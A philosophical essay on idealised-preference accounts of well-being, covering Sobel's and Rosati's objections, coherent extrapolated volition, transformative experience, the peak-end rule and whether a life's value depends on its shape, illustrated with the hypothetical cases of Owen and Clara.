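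Enoch's rejoinder to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, begins by observing that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all of those responses. A defence of idealising, *Normative Reasons*, compares value with colour. Even if colours depend on how things look to people, we can specify the conditions in which those looks count. A red car looks grey under some street lamps but is still red. The comparison works well for modest idealisation but less well for the movies, because people see cars in daylight every day, whereas nobody has ever seen a whole future life, let alone reflected on one for centuries.

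### When two ways of idealising disagree

Sobel's argument supports giving the viewer accurate information, but it doesn't determine how the viewer should then reflect, and different kinds of reflection could lead Owen to different preferences. Suppose he spends a year among Stoics, who tell him that outward circumstances do not matter to a good life, and a year among great musicians, who tell him that nothing matters as much as achievement. He hears the same arguments whichever group he visits first, but the order could change what he prefers. If he visits the Stoics first, he loses his ambition, and the musicians don't change his indifference between his two lives. If he visits the musicians first, he becomes so devoted to the cello that the Stoics seem to him to be making excuses, and he prefers the soloist's life.

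Let p be Owen's present preferences, and let S and M be the changes that the Stoics and the musicians make to whatever preferences he brings them. Going to the Stoics first gives M(S(p)), and going to the musicians first gives S(M(p)). If M(S(p)) ≠ S(M(p)), then "what Owen would want after hearing all the arguments" doesn't describe a single set of preferences unless one also specifies an order, and the arguments don't determine which order to use.

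The stopping point can matter as much as the order. One day after the screening, Owen might prefer teaching. After fifty years of thought he might prefer performing, and after five hundred he might prefer neither. If his preferences eventually settled on the same answer whatever order he considered things in, any late enough stopping point would give that answer. Nobody knows whether people's preferences would settle like that, because we can't observe anyone reflecting for centuries.

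Perhaps Owen himself could choose the procedure. Asking him afterwards wouldn't help, because the Stoic Owen will be glad he met the Stoics first and the ambitious Owen will be glad he didn't. Even a victim of brainwashing may be grateful for it. Asking him beforehand is better, but at 24 he may have no view about how to reflect, or several conflicting views. Telling him to decide by reflecting in the best way would be like telling a committee that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them. He might also have a firm but bad view, such as wanting to hear only from famous cellists.

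A process that makes someone's preferences stable may do so by removing much of what they cared about. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, discusses reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences fit with each other and with their preferences about what to prefer. He points out that it is very easy to get there by having "completely flat preferences". Someone who cares about nothing has no conflicts to resolve. If many very different people ended up with similar preferences, Armstrong would take it as a sign that the process had thrown away much of what they started with, though others might take it as a sign that they had all found the truth.

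Owen's indifference may mean that he has become wise, or just that he has stopped caring about music. Armstrong would rather use a messier process that preserves as many of a person's actual preferences as possible. He also advises against going so far into unfamiliar situations that people's moral categories break down, because people have never formed preferences about such situations. By that standard, Owen's five hundred years would be far too long.

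### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky faced these problems when he asked what an extremely powerful AI should aim at. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. Under the full proposal, the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were "more the people we wished we were", so far as their wishes agree. In a later version, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does while considering all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The two versions might pick out different viewers, because growing up together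 requires other people, while someone could consider all the arguments alone.

In Yudkowsky's version, nearly everything about the viewer changes. The extrapolation starts from people as they are and is supposed to follow their own wishes about how to change. If Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his hatred, Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The result concerns the future of the whole species. Yudkowsky considered starting from each individual's separate volition instead, but rejected this because any mistake in the programmers' rules for how individuals interact would then be permanent.

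Three of his terms are still useful for a single viewer. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. It is short if they would readily agree after an explanation, medium if they would first need a long education, and long if they would find the wish incomprehensible. *Spread* measures how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* measures how much the person contradicts themselves, for example by not wanting a banana if they get one and complaining if they don't.

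Owen's preference for teaching is probably a short distance away, since a frank conversation with a touring cellist might persuade him. His eventual indifference is at least a medium distance away. His long-run preferences have a lot of spread, because two visits in a different order would have left him devoted to the concert hall.

Yudkowsky thinks people who want to help a friend should stay within short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He allows an AI to go further but wants it to be much quicker to heed a distant warning than a distant instruction. Suppose our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Later in the essay he moves rules like this out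 of the AI's initial design because they might make the design too hard to improve. They still seem sensible for one person's life. A machine could warn Owen that he would one day regret giving up the cello, without pushing him towards a life whose point he can't yet see.

Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He can tolerate this as long as every endpoint is a good place to live. Someone has to judge whether they are, so he considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. He recognizes that a judge from the present could stop a disaster but might also stop an improvement. Even most American abolitionists of 1800, he suggests, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

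Owen could make the final decision himself. He could hear from the informed Owen, the Stoic Owen and the ambitious Owen, ask each for reasons, and decide which of them he wants to become. This keeps the decision with the person whose life it is, and he doesn't have to obey whichever of them has thought the longest. The objection is that his ignorance at 24 was the reason for idealising him. The conversations would make him less ignorant, but they would also start to change him, and the order in which he met the three could affect whom he believed.

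The choice of viewer may matter even for catastrophic futures, the subject of Russell's weaker claim, where one would expect all the viewers to agree. The actual Owen and the informed Owen would both reject a life in one of Russell's human battery farms, but the Stoic Owen might not. If he really believes that people can live equally well in any circumstances, he has no reason to prefer a school or a concert hall to a cage. A machine that had to protect Owen from catastrophe should therefore consult him just after he has watched the movies, rather than wait five hundred years for his final opinion.

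## Whether one person can take in two whole lives and compare them

To choose between the concert hall and the school, Owen has to experience one whole life, remember what he learned while he experiences the other, and then compare them. Several philosophers have argued that nobody could do this, however good their memory, because living through a life changes the person who has to judge it.

The simplest model of such a comparison comes from John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill counts one pleasure as better than another if almost all "competent judges", people who have experienced both, prefer it. This test, an ancestor of full-information accounts, works well for comparing swimming with cycling. Someone who has done both remembers what each is like, neither has changed what she enjoys, and she can try either again if she is unsure.

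Mill also applied the idea to whole ways of living. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and added that a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both. It is doubtful that Socrates knows both, because although he has had idle afternoons, he hasn't lived a life in which he never thinks of philosophy and never misses it. A competent judge of both lives would have to live each of them.

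### One life after the other

Clara is 22 and half believes in God. In one of her movies she enters an enclosed convent, where she prays seven times a day, seldom speaks and never leaves, and her faith becomes the centre of her life. In the other she imports wine, travels, marries, brings up two daughters and loses her faith at about thirty, which she barely notices. In both movies, the older Clara is glad of the life she has led.

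Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no viewer could become fully acquainted with lives as different as these. In a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, crazy88 and a co-author set out the two claims behind his argument. People can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The viewer could keep her memories of the first life while she lives the second (the serial version), or lose them before the second begins (the amnesia version).

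In the serial version, if Clara watches the convent movie first, she begins the wine merchant's life remembering sixty years of prayer. Dinner parties seem loud to her, and at dusk she notices that nobody is singing Vespers. The merchant enjoys the parties and has never thought about Vespers, so Clara isn't experiencing these circumstances as the merchant does. If she watches the movies in the other order, she misses the daughters she had as a merchant while she kneels in the convent chapel.

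The test should let Clara compare the convent life with the merchant's life as each would feel if she entered it in her state of mind at 22. But the first life she watches changes her state of mind. If she watches the convent life first, she experiences the merchant's life as someone already shaped by the convent. Reversing the order creates the same problem for the convent life, so neither order gives her both lives as she would really live them.

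Even very similar lives have this problem. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had many kisses can't experience another the way a person who has never kissed anybody would. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, points out that if several of a person's possible lives include 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination can shock the viewer only once. Every life contains surprises, so the serial version can never give a viewer perfect acquaintance with both lives.

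The error doesn't always matter, though. If Clara were choosing between importing wine in Lisbon and importing it in Porto, the first kiss in the second movie might move her a little less than the one in the first, but that would be unlikely to change her choice. One could check for the effect by imagining two copies of Clara who watch the movies in opposite orders. If both choose Lisbon, the order didn't determine their choice. If the choice is between the convent and the wine business, the two copies could easily disagree, and the test gives no reason to believe one of them over the other.

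Watching both lives again wouldn't settle the comparison. As Campbell reports, the philosopher Don Loeb objected in 1995 that the number of repetitions can affect the viewer, who may become bored, bitter or indifferent. If Clara has lived each life three times, for example, the merchant's jokes may bore her because she knows them by heart.

### Wiping the memory between lives

The amnesia version solves this problem by returning Clara to her state of mind at 22 before the second movie, so she experiences both A|c and B|c. But if she never regains her memory of the first life, she can't compare it with the second. The same would be true of Lisbon and Porto.

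Clara might leave herself a note after each movie, giving the life a mark out of ten. The nun would give hers nine because she had grown close to God, and the merchant would give hers nine because she had seen the world and raised two happy children. The two marks are on different scales, so they don't show that Clara is indifferent between the two lives.

Sobel's amnesia version therefore restores all the memories at the end. Campbell compares this to waking from a dream. The dreamer believes the dream is real while it lasts, and on waking remembers it vividly, along with earlier dreams and ordinary life. On this model, the person who wakes up compares the two lives after both are over.

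Sobel's main objection to this version, in crazy88's summary, is that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. The nun experienced prayer as a conversation with God. If Clara wakes up as a doubter, she remembers a woman in a cold chapel who believed that someone was listening. If she wakes up as a believer, she remembers the merchant's painless loss of faith as the worst thing that ever happened to her. Her memories could be accurate about every sensation in both cases, but what they mean to her depends on whether she believes in God, and at 22 she hasn't made up her mind.

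Sobel also worried that the process might drive the viewer insane. A viewer who had known the best lives open to her might also conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as people might judge the prospect of living with severe brain damage. Both worries are most serious for full-information accounts, because their viewer has to know every life she might lead. Russell's viewer watches only two lives, and she could start afresh for each new pair.

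Campbell defends the amnesia version, but he gives the viewer the easier task of ranking lives by satisfaction, meaning how good each one felt overall. He argues that satisfaction is a fact about the experience itself, so different viewers should all report it the same way, and he suggests that even a lab rat might do so by pressing levers. He uses this to answer an objection he adapts from the philosopher Connie Rosati, that nobody can fully appreciate both a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same time. Campbell agrees, but replies that people can compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream even though they can't taste both at once.

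This is a good reply if the question is which life felt better, but it works less well for preferences, as one of Campbell's own examples suggests. The most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and he hopes most people would not want it for themselves even if they knew this. To reject that life, a viewer needs standards of her own, and Clara's standards when she wakes up are in doubt.

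One could give up on comparing the two lives jointly. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for you depends on your attitude to it while you lead it. On that view, no one has to take in both lives, and preferences between two lives no longer determine which is better. This may be a sensible view of welfare, but it can't replace Russell's definition, because approving of one's own life, as the nun and the merchant each do, is not the same as preferring it to the other life.

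### Whose verdict it is

Norlin (1995) finds two arguments in Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). One is that a viewer who could appreciate very different lives may be impossible. Someone who decides whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged. A viewer able to appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no character of her own from which to prefer either.

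Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't show that such a viewer is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Some real people also come fairly close. There are women who spent decades in a convent, then left and married, and they have definite opinions about which life they prefer. They experienced the two lives one after the other, which biases their comparison, but they haven't lost their characters.

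Rosati also questions why anyone should defer to the viewer, even if such a viewer could exist. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. The viewer needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, but the woman herself may lack it. She may then care no more about the viewer's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares what an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would order for dessert. Campbell expects that living through other perspectives would make an obtuse viewer less obtuse, but this would worsen the problem by making the viewer less like the person she speaks for.

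Norlin considers it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what such a viewer wanted for them. Clara would surely want to hear from a version of herself who had lived both lives, but whether she accepted that viewer's choice as her own preference would probably depend on the reasons for it. She might recognise herself in a viewer who chose the convent because she hated having to sell things. If the viewer chose it for a sense of God's presence that came after thirty years of silence, Clara could fairly object that this is the preference of someone who has become a nun, and not her own.

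Loeb goes further in a passage quoted in Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025). He says a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see how the counterpart's motivations could bear on that person's good. His objection also covers what the counterpart wants on the person's behalf, so making the viewer an adviser wouldn't avoid it. Russell's viewer knows far less than Loeb's counterpart, but if each movie covers sixty years, Clara wakes up remembering 120 years from the movies and only 22 from her own life.

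Loeb also objected that learning enough would take lifetimes. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer gwern's summary of the debate, answers that a sufficiently powerful mind needn't have such human limits. That removes the practical difficulty but strengthens Loeb's other objection, since a mind without human limits is even less like Clara's.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the informed viewer against Rosati. Rosati had argued that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu proposes counting a person's ideals among her motives. If Clara already wishes she were less restless, that wish gives the nun's opinion some authority for her, but without such a wish, Rosati's objection remains.

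### No neutral way to show a life

Another difficulty is that a person would have to be changed before they could take in both movies. Arguing against Brandt's theory, Velleman (1988) pointed out in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that nobody is capable of knowing everything. As Campbell quotes him, making someone know everything would require large changes to their psychology, and many different changes might work. If these led to different desires, there would be no single answer to what the person would want. Clara's brain would need some alteration to hold 120 extra years, and one alteration might leave her calmer than another.

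Velleman also held that there is no neutral way to represent the facts to the viewer. Showing each life as the woman living it experiences it seems to solve this problem. The nun hears the bell before dawn as a summons, while a visitor hears an alarm clock, so the convent movie should present it as the nun hears it. But each movie then includes its heroine's opinions too, so Clara feels sorry for people in business throughout the sixty years of one movie and for nuns throughout the sixty years of the other.

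It gives no guidance about facts that neither woman experiences. Clara may care most about whether God exists. If the movies leave that out, she can't tell whether the nun had a lifelong friendship with God or was mistaken all her life. A narrator could tell her, but then, as with Daniel's affair, the movies might add nothing to the verdict.

### Experiences that change the person who has them

*Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes a similar problem in choices people actually face. Paul imagines that one painless bite would make you immortal, with new senses and a need to drink animal blood. Your friends have all become vampires and love it, but they say a human can't understand what it is like. You therefore can't compare the two lives by imagining them. You also can't simply rely on your friends, because they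 now have vampires' preferences.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it. She calls an experience personally transformative if it changes the person deeply, including what they care about. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) gives tasting Vegemite as an example of the first kind and becoming a parent as one that can be both.

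Paul's example of the first kind is durian, which Russell also uses. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul argues that someone who has never tasted durian can't assign a value to tasting it and so, in a sense, has no preference between durian and pineapple for breakfast. Under Russell's definition, however, that person has a preference before the first bite, because it depends on what they would say afterwards. That seems right for breakfast, since tasting durian doesn't otherwise change a person.

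The movies can also fill some much larger gaps in knowledge. Paul describes a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. A virtual experience could let him hear. Afterward he could presumably still remember sound, as people who go deaf in adulthood do, and he could weigh it against the life he already values.

Parenthood is a harder case because Paul considers the parent's attachment to the actual child one of the most important features of the experience. When Clara wakes up, she remembers her two daughters at every age, and they don't exist. She may choose the merchant's life to get them back, as a bereaved mother would. It would be odd to say that the 22-year-old Clara had preferred that life for their sake all along. But a movie that kept her from becoming attached to them would leave out much of what it is like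 to be their mother.

So the movie removes Paul's first problem, but in cases like this it does so by causing the second while the person watches. Restoring Clara's earlier state of mind doesn't fully separate the two problems, because she has to remember loving her daughters to know what it was like, and a vivid enough memory of loving someone is hard to tell apart from still loving them.

Paul suggests that people facing such choices should decide whether they want to discover who they will become. Clara can ask herself that today, without watching any movies. If curiosity is her main reason for entering the convent, her choice between the movies may not reflect it, because a viewer who has already been a nun for sixty years has nothing left to discover.

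### How much acquaintance a verdict needs

All these objections are strongest when the viewer must know everything about each life. Fumagalli argues that they don't apply to more modest theories. In the theories he defends, an informed preference is one a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement. Information comes in degrees, and how much a person needs can vary with the choice. Norlin similarly argues that Rosati could perhaps accept an account that requires only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having. Even Sobel, fifteen years after attacking informed-desire accounts, still thought they were the most plausible theories of well-being available.

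Russell's wording leaves room for this reply, because he asks for "sufficient" detail, not complete detail. Religious orders already rely on partial acquaintance. A candidate lives in the convent for some months and then spends at least a year as a novice before she takes any vows. Most novices learn a good deal about silence and early mornings in that time and remain recognisably themselves, but it is too short to teach Clara what the thirtieth year in the convent is like, which may be what matters most. A longer screening would leave her better informed but also less like the person whose preference is in question, and no length is obviously the right compromise.

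Perhaps someone can judge a life well without having lived it. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 dissertation that someone could assess a life from facts about it, without adopting its point of view. He doubted that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. This is plausible for a doctor who advises against heroin without having tried it, and an aunt who has known many nuns might help Clara more than any number of movies would. It is much less plausible for the durian, because the experience of eating it is nearly all there is to judge.

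Crazy88 and the co-author propose dividing the comparison among different versions of a person, who would each develop along their own path, then vote and trade with one another in a kind of parliament. Nobody would need amnesia, but no member would have experienced all the lives, so each might misjudge how good their own is. The two writers acknowledge that this could invalidate a definition of what is valuable for someone, though perhaps not a method for estimating it, since an AI could use a method that sometimes erred. With only two lives, the parliament would also be tied, because the nun would vote for the convent and the merchant for the wine business.

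Many pairs of lives are easy to compare. In the discussion below gwern's summary, one reader imagines that Alice and Bob each live for a single day, which Alice spends reading a good book and Bob spends being beaten up by angry baboons. The reader judges Alice's life to be better and concludes that Sobel can't have proved such judgements impossible. The reply is that solving one easy case doesn't refute a claim about the general case, just as seeing that one simple computer program will halt doesn't provide a method for deciding whether any program will. Both are right, because Sobel's argument counts against a viewer who can rank every pair of lives, but it doesn't rule out judging easy cases like this one.

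Another reader suggests that an account of well-being can leave some of the remaining pairs undecided, just as a definition of baldness can leave some heads undecided. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend A and others recommend B, the reader would call the two lives incomparable. In the two-movie test, Clara would then prefer A to B only if every reasonable way of showing her the movies would lead her to choose A. Russell would have to allow a third answer besides preference and indifference, but he would no longer need to find the one correct way to show the movies.

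Under this rule, only permanent amnesia makes the test fail for every pair, and nobody has to use amnesia. The order of the movies and the way they present the facts can affect any verdict slightly, but they change the answer only when the choice is close or a life alters the standards Clara judges it by. Lisbon and Porto cause little trouble, since she would care about much the same things in either city. Distance from her present life only partly explains which choices cause trouble, because she would reject life in a human battery farm before, during and after the movie, even though it is further from anything she knows than the convent is.

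The hardest lives to judge are those that make the people living them approve of them. The convent does this to the nun, the wine business does it to the merchant, and a life of ease does it to Russell's lotus eaters, who are content to grow feebler as machines run civilisation. If Clara's memories return to a mind that still has its old concerns, she might see sixty years as a lotus eater as something she enjoyed but would not choose again, the way some people see a year they spent drunk. If she instead watches that movie first and keeps all the changes it made in her, she may spend the second movie wishing she could go back.

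## How memory and the order of events affect the judgement of a whole life

When Clara's memories return after the screenings, she has to turn 120 years of experience into one verdict. Even if she remembers every day accurately, she will form an overall impression of the convent and another of the wine business rather than add up the days. Psychologists have found that such impressions depend heavily on a few moments.

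### Two trials in cold water

One experiment resembles the two-movie test on a small scale, because its subjects lived through both options before choosing between them. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students at the University of California put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at about 14.1°C, which is moderately painful, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand spent 60 seconds at that temperature and then another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to about 15.2°C. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one, with seven minutes between trials.

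The students turned a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the average was about 8.4 in both trials. During the extra 30 seconds it fell by 2.65 points, but most students still found the water distinctly unpleasant.

The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69 percent) chose the long one, though it contained all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 did so. Russell calls this a "great majority" in *Human Compatible*, which slightly overstates two thirds, but nobody would have chosen the long trial if everyone had wanted to minimise pain. The milder ending seems to explain the preference. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

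The result fits the peak-end rule. People judge a past experience roughly by averaging how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. They give little weight to how long it lasted, a tendency called duration neglect. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people judged a stranger's ordeal from discomfort ratings taken every five minutes. They thought an ordeal rated 2, 5, 8 was much worse than one rated 2, 5, 8, 4. The second has more total discomfort (19 against 15), but its peak and end average 6, compared with 8 for the first.

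Similarly, in a hospital study, colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how bad patients later said the procedure had been. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the results of many such studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration or of how an experience began.

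Kahneman and colleagues distinguish remembering an experience from evaluating it, and they think the problem here lies mostly in the evaluation. Perfect recall might therefore not protect a viewer from it. Just over half of the students correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had almost no bearing on what they chose. The people who judged the stranger's ordeal had the ratings in front of them, so they had nothing to remember. Clara could likewise know exactly how many years she spent in the convent and still give the number hardly any weight.

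### Whether the students made a mistake

Kahneman later described the conflict as one between two selves, a description Russell uses on page 238. The experiencing self feels each moment, while the remembering self looks back afterwards and makes the decisions. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an instrument, the hedonimeter, that would continuously record the experiencing self's level of pleasure. On a hedonist view, the value of an experience is the sum of these readings. The remembering self chooses the long trial even though it is worse for the experiencing self.

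Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, and they have good evidence. After choosing, the students tended to say, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst moment. Nobody mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one student muttered that his own choice didn't seem to make much sense. The researchers also doubt that anyone who had finished 60 seconds in the water would turn down a dry towel to spend 30 more seconds in it. They didn't test this, but their doubt seems justified.

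Suppose a doctor could add a few minutes of milder pain to the end of a procedure so that patients remember it less badly. Patients who hear about this beforehand will probably refuse, but those who have been through both versions will probably ask for the longer one. We normally trust people with first-hand experience over people who have only heard a description, and the two-movie test depends on this. In this case, however, first-hand experience seems to mislead the patients.

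Russell is reluctant to conclude that the remembering self is wrong in general. He notes that Kahneman himself wrote that a theory of well-being "that ignores what people want cannot be sustained". If Harriet has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret hedonimeter readings added up to more for Coke. Russell argues (page 239) that no law requires people's preferences between experiences to follow the sum of how each moment felt.

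His example is a choice between two sequences of pleasure, [10,10,10,10,10] and [0,0,40,0,0]. The first adds up to 50 and the second to 40, so anyone who goes by the sum must choose the first. But Harriet may prefer the second, perhaps because she judges a sequence by its best moment, which is worth 10 in the first and 40 in the second.

The sum also depends on what the numbers mean. If they only rank moments from worse to better, squaring every number would leave the ranking unchanged, but the first sequence would then add up to 500 and the second to 1,600, so the sum would favour the second. Adding makes sense only if a moment rated 40 contains four times as much of something as a moment rated 10. Unless a hedonimeter could establish that, no one could say that Harriet had made an arithmetical mistake.

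The peak-end rule would also favour Harriet's sequence, since its peak and end average 20, against 10 for the other. So her choice alone doesn't show whether she cares about great moments or has neglected duration. One way to find out is to lay the two sequences side by side, point out how long each part lasts, and ask again. If she still wants the single great moment, she isn't confused. Most of the students in the cold-water experiment would presumably change their minds once they saw that one trial was just the other with extra pain. Kahneman's reading therefore seems right for the students, and Russell's for Harriet.

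### When values add up over time

Russell says that mathematical models began adding up rewards because it was convenient. Justifications came later, as technical assumptions that make adding rational but "need not hold in reality". One of these is stationarity. Suppose two sequences begin with the same event, a. Stationarity requires that deleting this shared event and moving everything else forward one step leaves the person's preference between them unchanged:

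(a, x₂, x₃, …) ≽ (a, y₂, y₃, …) if and only if (x₂, x₃, …) ≽ (y₂, y₃, …).

This looks harmless, but it has large consequences. Add the assumption that how someone trades off two periods never depends on what happens in the others, along with some mathematical conditions that rule out sudden jumps in preference. The value of a sequence must then take the form

V = u(x₁) + δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃) + …

Here u gives the value of a single period, and δ is a fixed number that sets how much each period counts compared with the one before it. If δ is 1, all periods count equally and V is the sum of their values.

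If Harriet cares only about the best moment, her preferences are not stationary. She is indifferent between [50,10,10] and [50,0,40], because the best moment in both is 50. But without the opening 50, she prefers [0,40] to [10,10].

Stationarity can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Russell mentions that the memory of a wedding day, or of an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam, can carry a person through years of drudgery. Suppose a couple marry in a fishing village and can then stay or move to a city. They might prefer to stay because every walk past the harbour reminds them of the wedding. If they had married somewhere else, they would prefer the city. This violates stationarity because both futures begin with the same wedding, and removing it reverses the couple's preference.

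Someone who thinks a life's value is the sum of the value of its years can reply that the pleasure of remembering the wedding counts towards the years in which the couple remember it. But then nobody can say what a year in the village is worth without knowing what came before it. The reply also doesn't account for Harriet's preference, because she would want her one great moment even if she forgot it immediately.

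### Short brilliant lives

People might take duration more seriously when they judge a whole life than when they judge a short experience, such as cold water or a colonoscopy. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi tested this in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), in three studies where people rated brief accounts of lives. Readers consistently neglected duration. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with extra years that were only mildly pleasant. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. Readers also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it continued for some moderately bad years. The researchers called this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian novelist who survived Soviet labour camps.

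Readers must have given the ending extra weight, because the effects were weaker when the extra years came in the middle. Simple averaging could explain why both effects occurred, since mildly pleasant years lower the average of a wonderful life and moderately bad years raise the average of a terrible one, but it would give the same result wherever the years were added.

Suppose that, as with the offer of a dry towel, we asked someone at the end of thirty wonderful years whether they would like five more that are merely pleasant or would rather die now. Very few would choose to die. Yet readers who look at the finished life from outside, as the viewer in the two-movie test does, rate the longer version lower. This suggests that the readers were making a mistake similar to the students'.

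A more sympathetic interpretation, at least of the Solzhenitsyn effect, is that the readers may have valued the improvement from a terrible life to a merely bad one for its own sake. Philosophers had defended a similar view before the psychologists ran their studies.

### Lives that rise and lives that fall

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) asks the reader to imagine two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then leads through struggle to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters in midlife and a miserable old age. He stipulates that each moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the totals are the same. He thinks most people would still say the life that improves is better. If that judgement is reasonable, a life's value is not just the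 sum of the value of its moments.

*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) quotes a numerical example of a similar case from the philosopher Larry Temkin. Two lives are each divided into five periods of twenty years. The periods of one life score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and those of the other score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, so both lives total 250. If the last period of the falling life scored 12 instead of 10, adding the scores would make it the better life, and many people find that hard to believe.

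The main objection is that people don't accept the stipulation that both lives contain equal well-being. They may silently assume that misery is worse in old age than in childhood, or that adults enjoy success more deeply than children enjoy play. The rising life would then contain more well-being, and this larger total would explain why they prefer it. Velleman replies that people who prefer the rising life wouldn't give such reasons if asked. He thinks they would say that, other things being equal, a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse.

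This reply is not very strong, because people can misjudge the things they are comparing without noticing. Most of the students in the cold-water experiment thought the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. Many of the students who read about Nozick's experience machine also failed to accept the scenario's assumptions.

Velleman's other argument against simply adding up well-being over a life is harder to dismiss. If well-being did add up, someone who had read the first few chapters of a biography could say that its subject, after a happy childhood, was already "fifteen years to the good". Readers don't judge a life that way, even though they think they know how well those fifteen years went.

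The peak-end rule may also distort the choice between Temkin's two lives. Both peak at 90, but the rising life ends at 90 and the falling one at 10, so their averages of peak and end are 90 and 50. Someone who judged lives by the same shortcut as the cold-water students would strongly prefer the rising life, whether or not improvement has any value.

Velleman's best examples avoid this worry because he doesn't think timing matters by itself. He imagines a politician who knows nothing about his life and can have ten years of success either in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman expects him to be more or less indifferent until he learns that the later success would crown a slow ascent and the earlier one would come before a collapse. On this view, the value of a life depends on how its events are related. Winning an election after years of work makes the work worthwhile, whereas winning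 the lottery and retiring makes it unnecessary, even if the politician feels equally good afterwards.

He makes the same point with two marriages. In one life, ten unhappy years end in divorce, and you immediately remarry happily. In the other, the ten unhappy years lead to happiness with the same person as the relationship matures. Every moment is as good in one life as in the other, so the two lives have the same total, the same peak and the same ending. Adding and the peak-end rule would both make you indifferent. Someone who still prefers to have rescued the first marriage must care about how the bad years are connected to the good ones. (One might say that the second life just satisfies an old wish to make the marriage work. Velleman asks us to imagine an equally strong wish, all along, to start again with someone else, and finds that he still prefers the life in which the effort paid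 off.)

Some dispute that a rising shape makes a life better. *All's Well That Ends Well?* (2025) describes a rich old person who lost all memory of the first half of life in an accident and has hired an investigator to learn about those years. The investigator finds that they were horrible and presents this as good news, because it means the life has improved over time, but it hardly seems like good news. If a rising shape were worth much, parents would also have some reason to make their children's early years slightly worse. Someone who values a rising shape can reply that the lost happiness always outweighs the gain from the shape, but then the shape is worth so little that it could only break ties between otherwise equal lives.

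The same paper proposes that the end of a life counts for more than other parts. This would give us a reason to prefer the rising life without giving us a reason to spoil anyone's childhood. In support, the paper suggests that it would be worse to learn that someone you loved spent their last moments in agony than that they suffered just as much, without your knowledge, in the middle of their life. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi's readers seem to have shared this intuition, but that doesn't settle whether it is right. The philosopher treats the extra weight people give to endings as evidence about what makes a life good, while the psychologist treats it as a bias.

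Dorsey argues that the shape of a life can matter even if the life's value is the sum of the values of its moments. He compares O. J. Simpson, the American football star who ended up in prison, with an invented woman who goes from prison to a celebrated career as a basketball coach. In his view, later events can change how good earlier ones were, so Simpson's triumphs on the field were worth less than they seemed at the time because of what followed. Velleman's stipulation of equal moments would then no longer hold.

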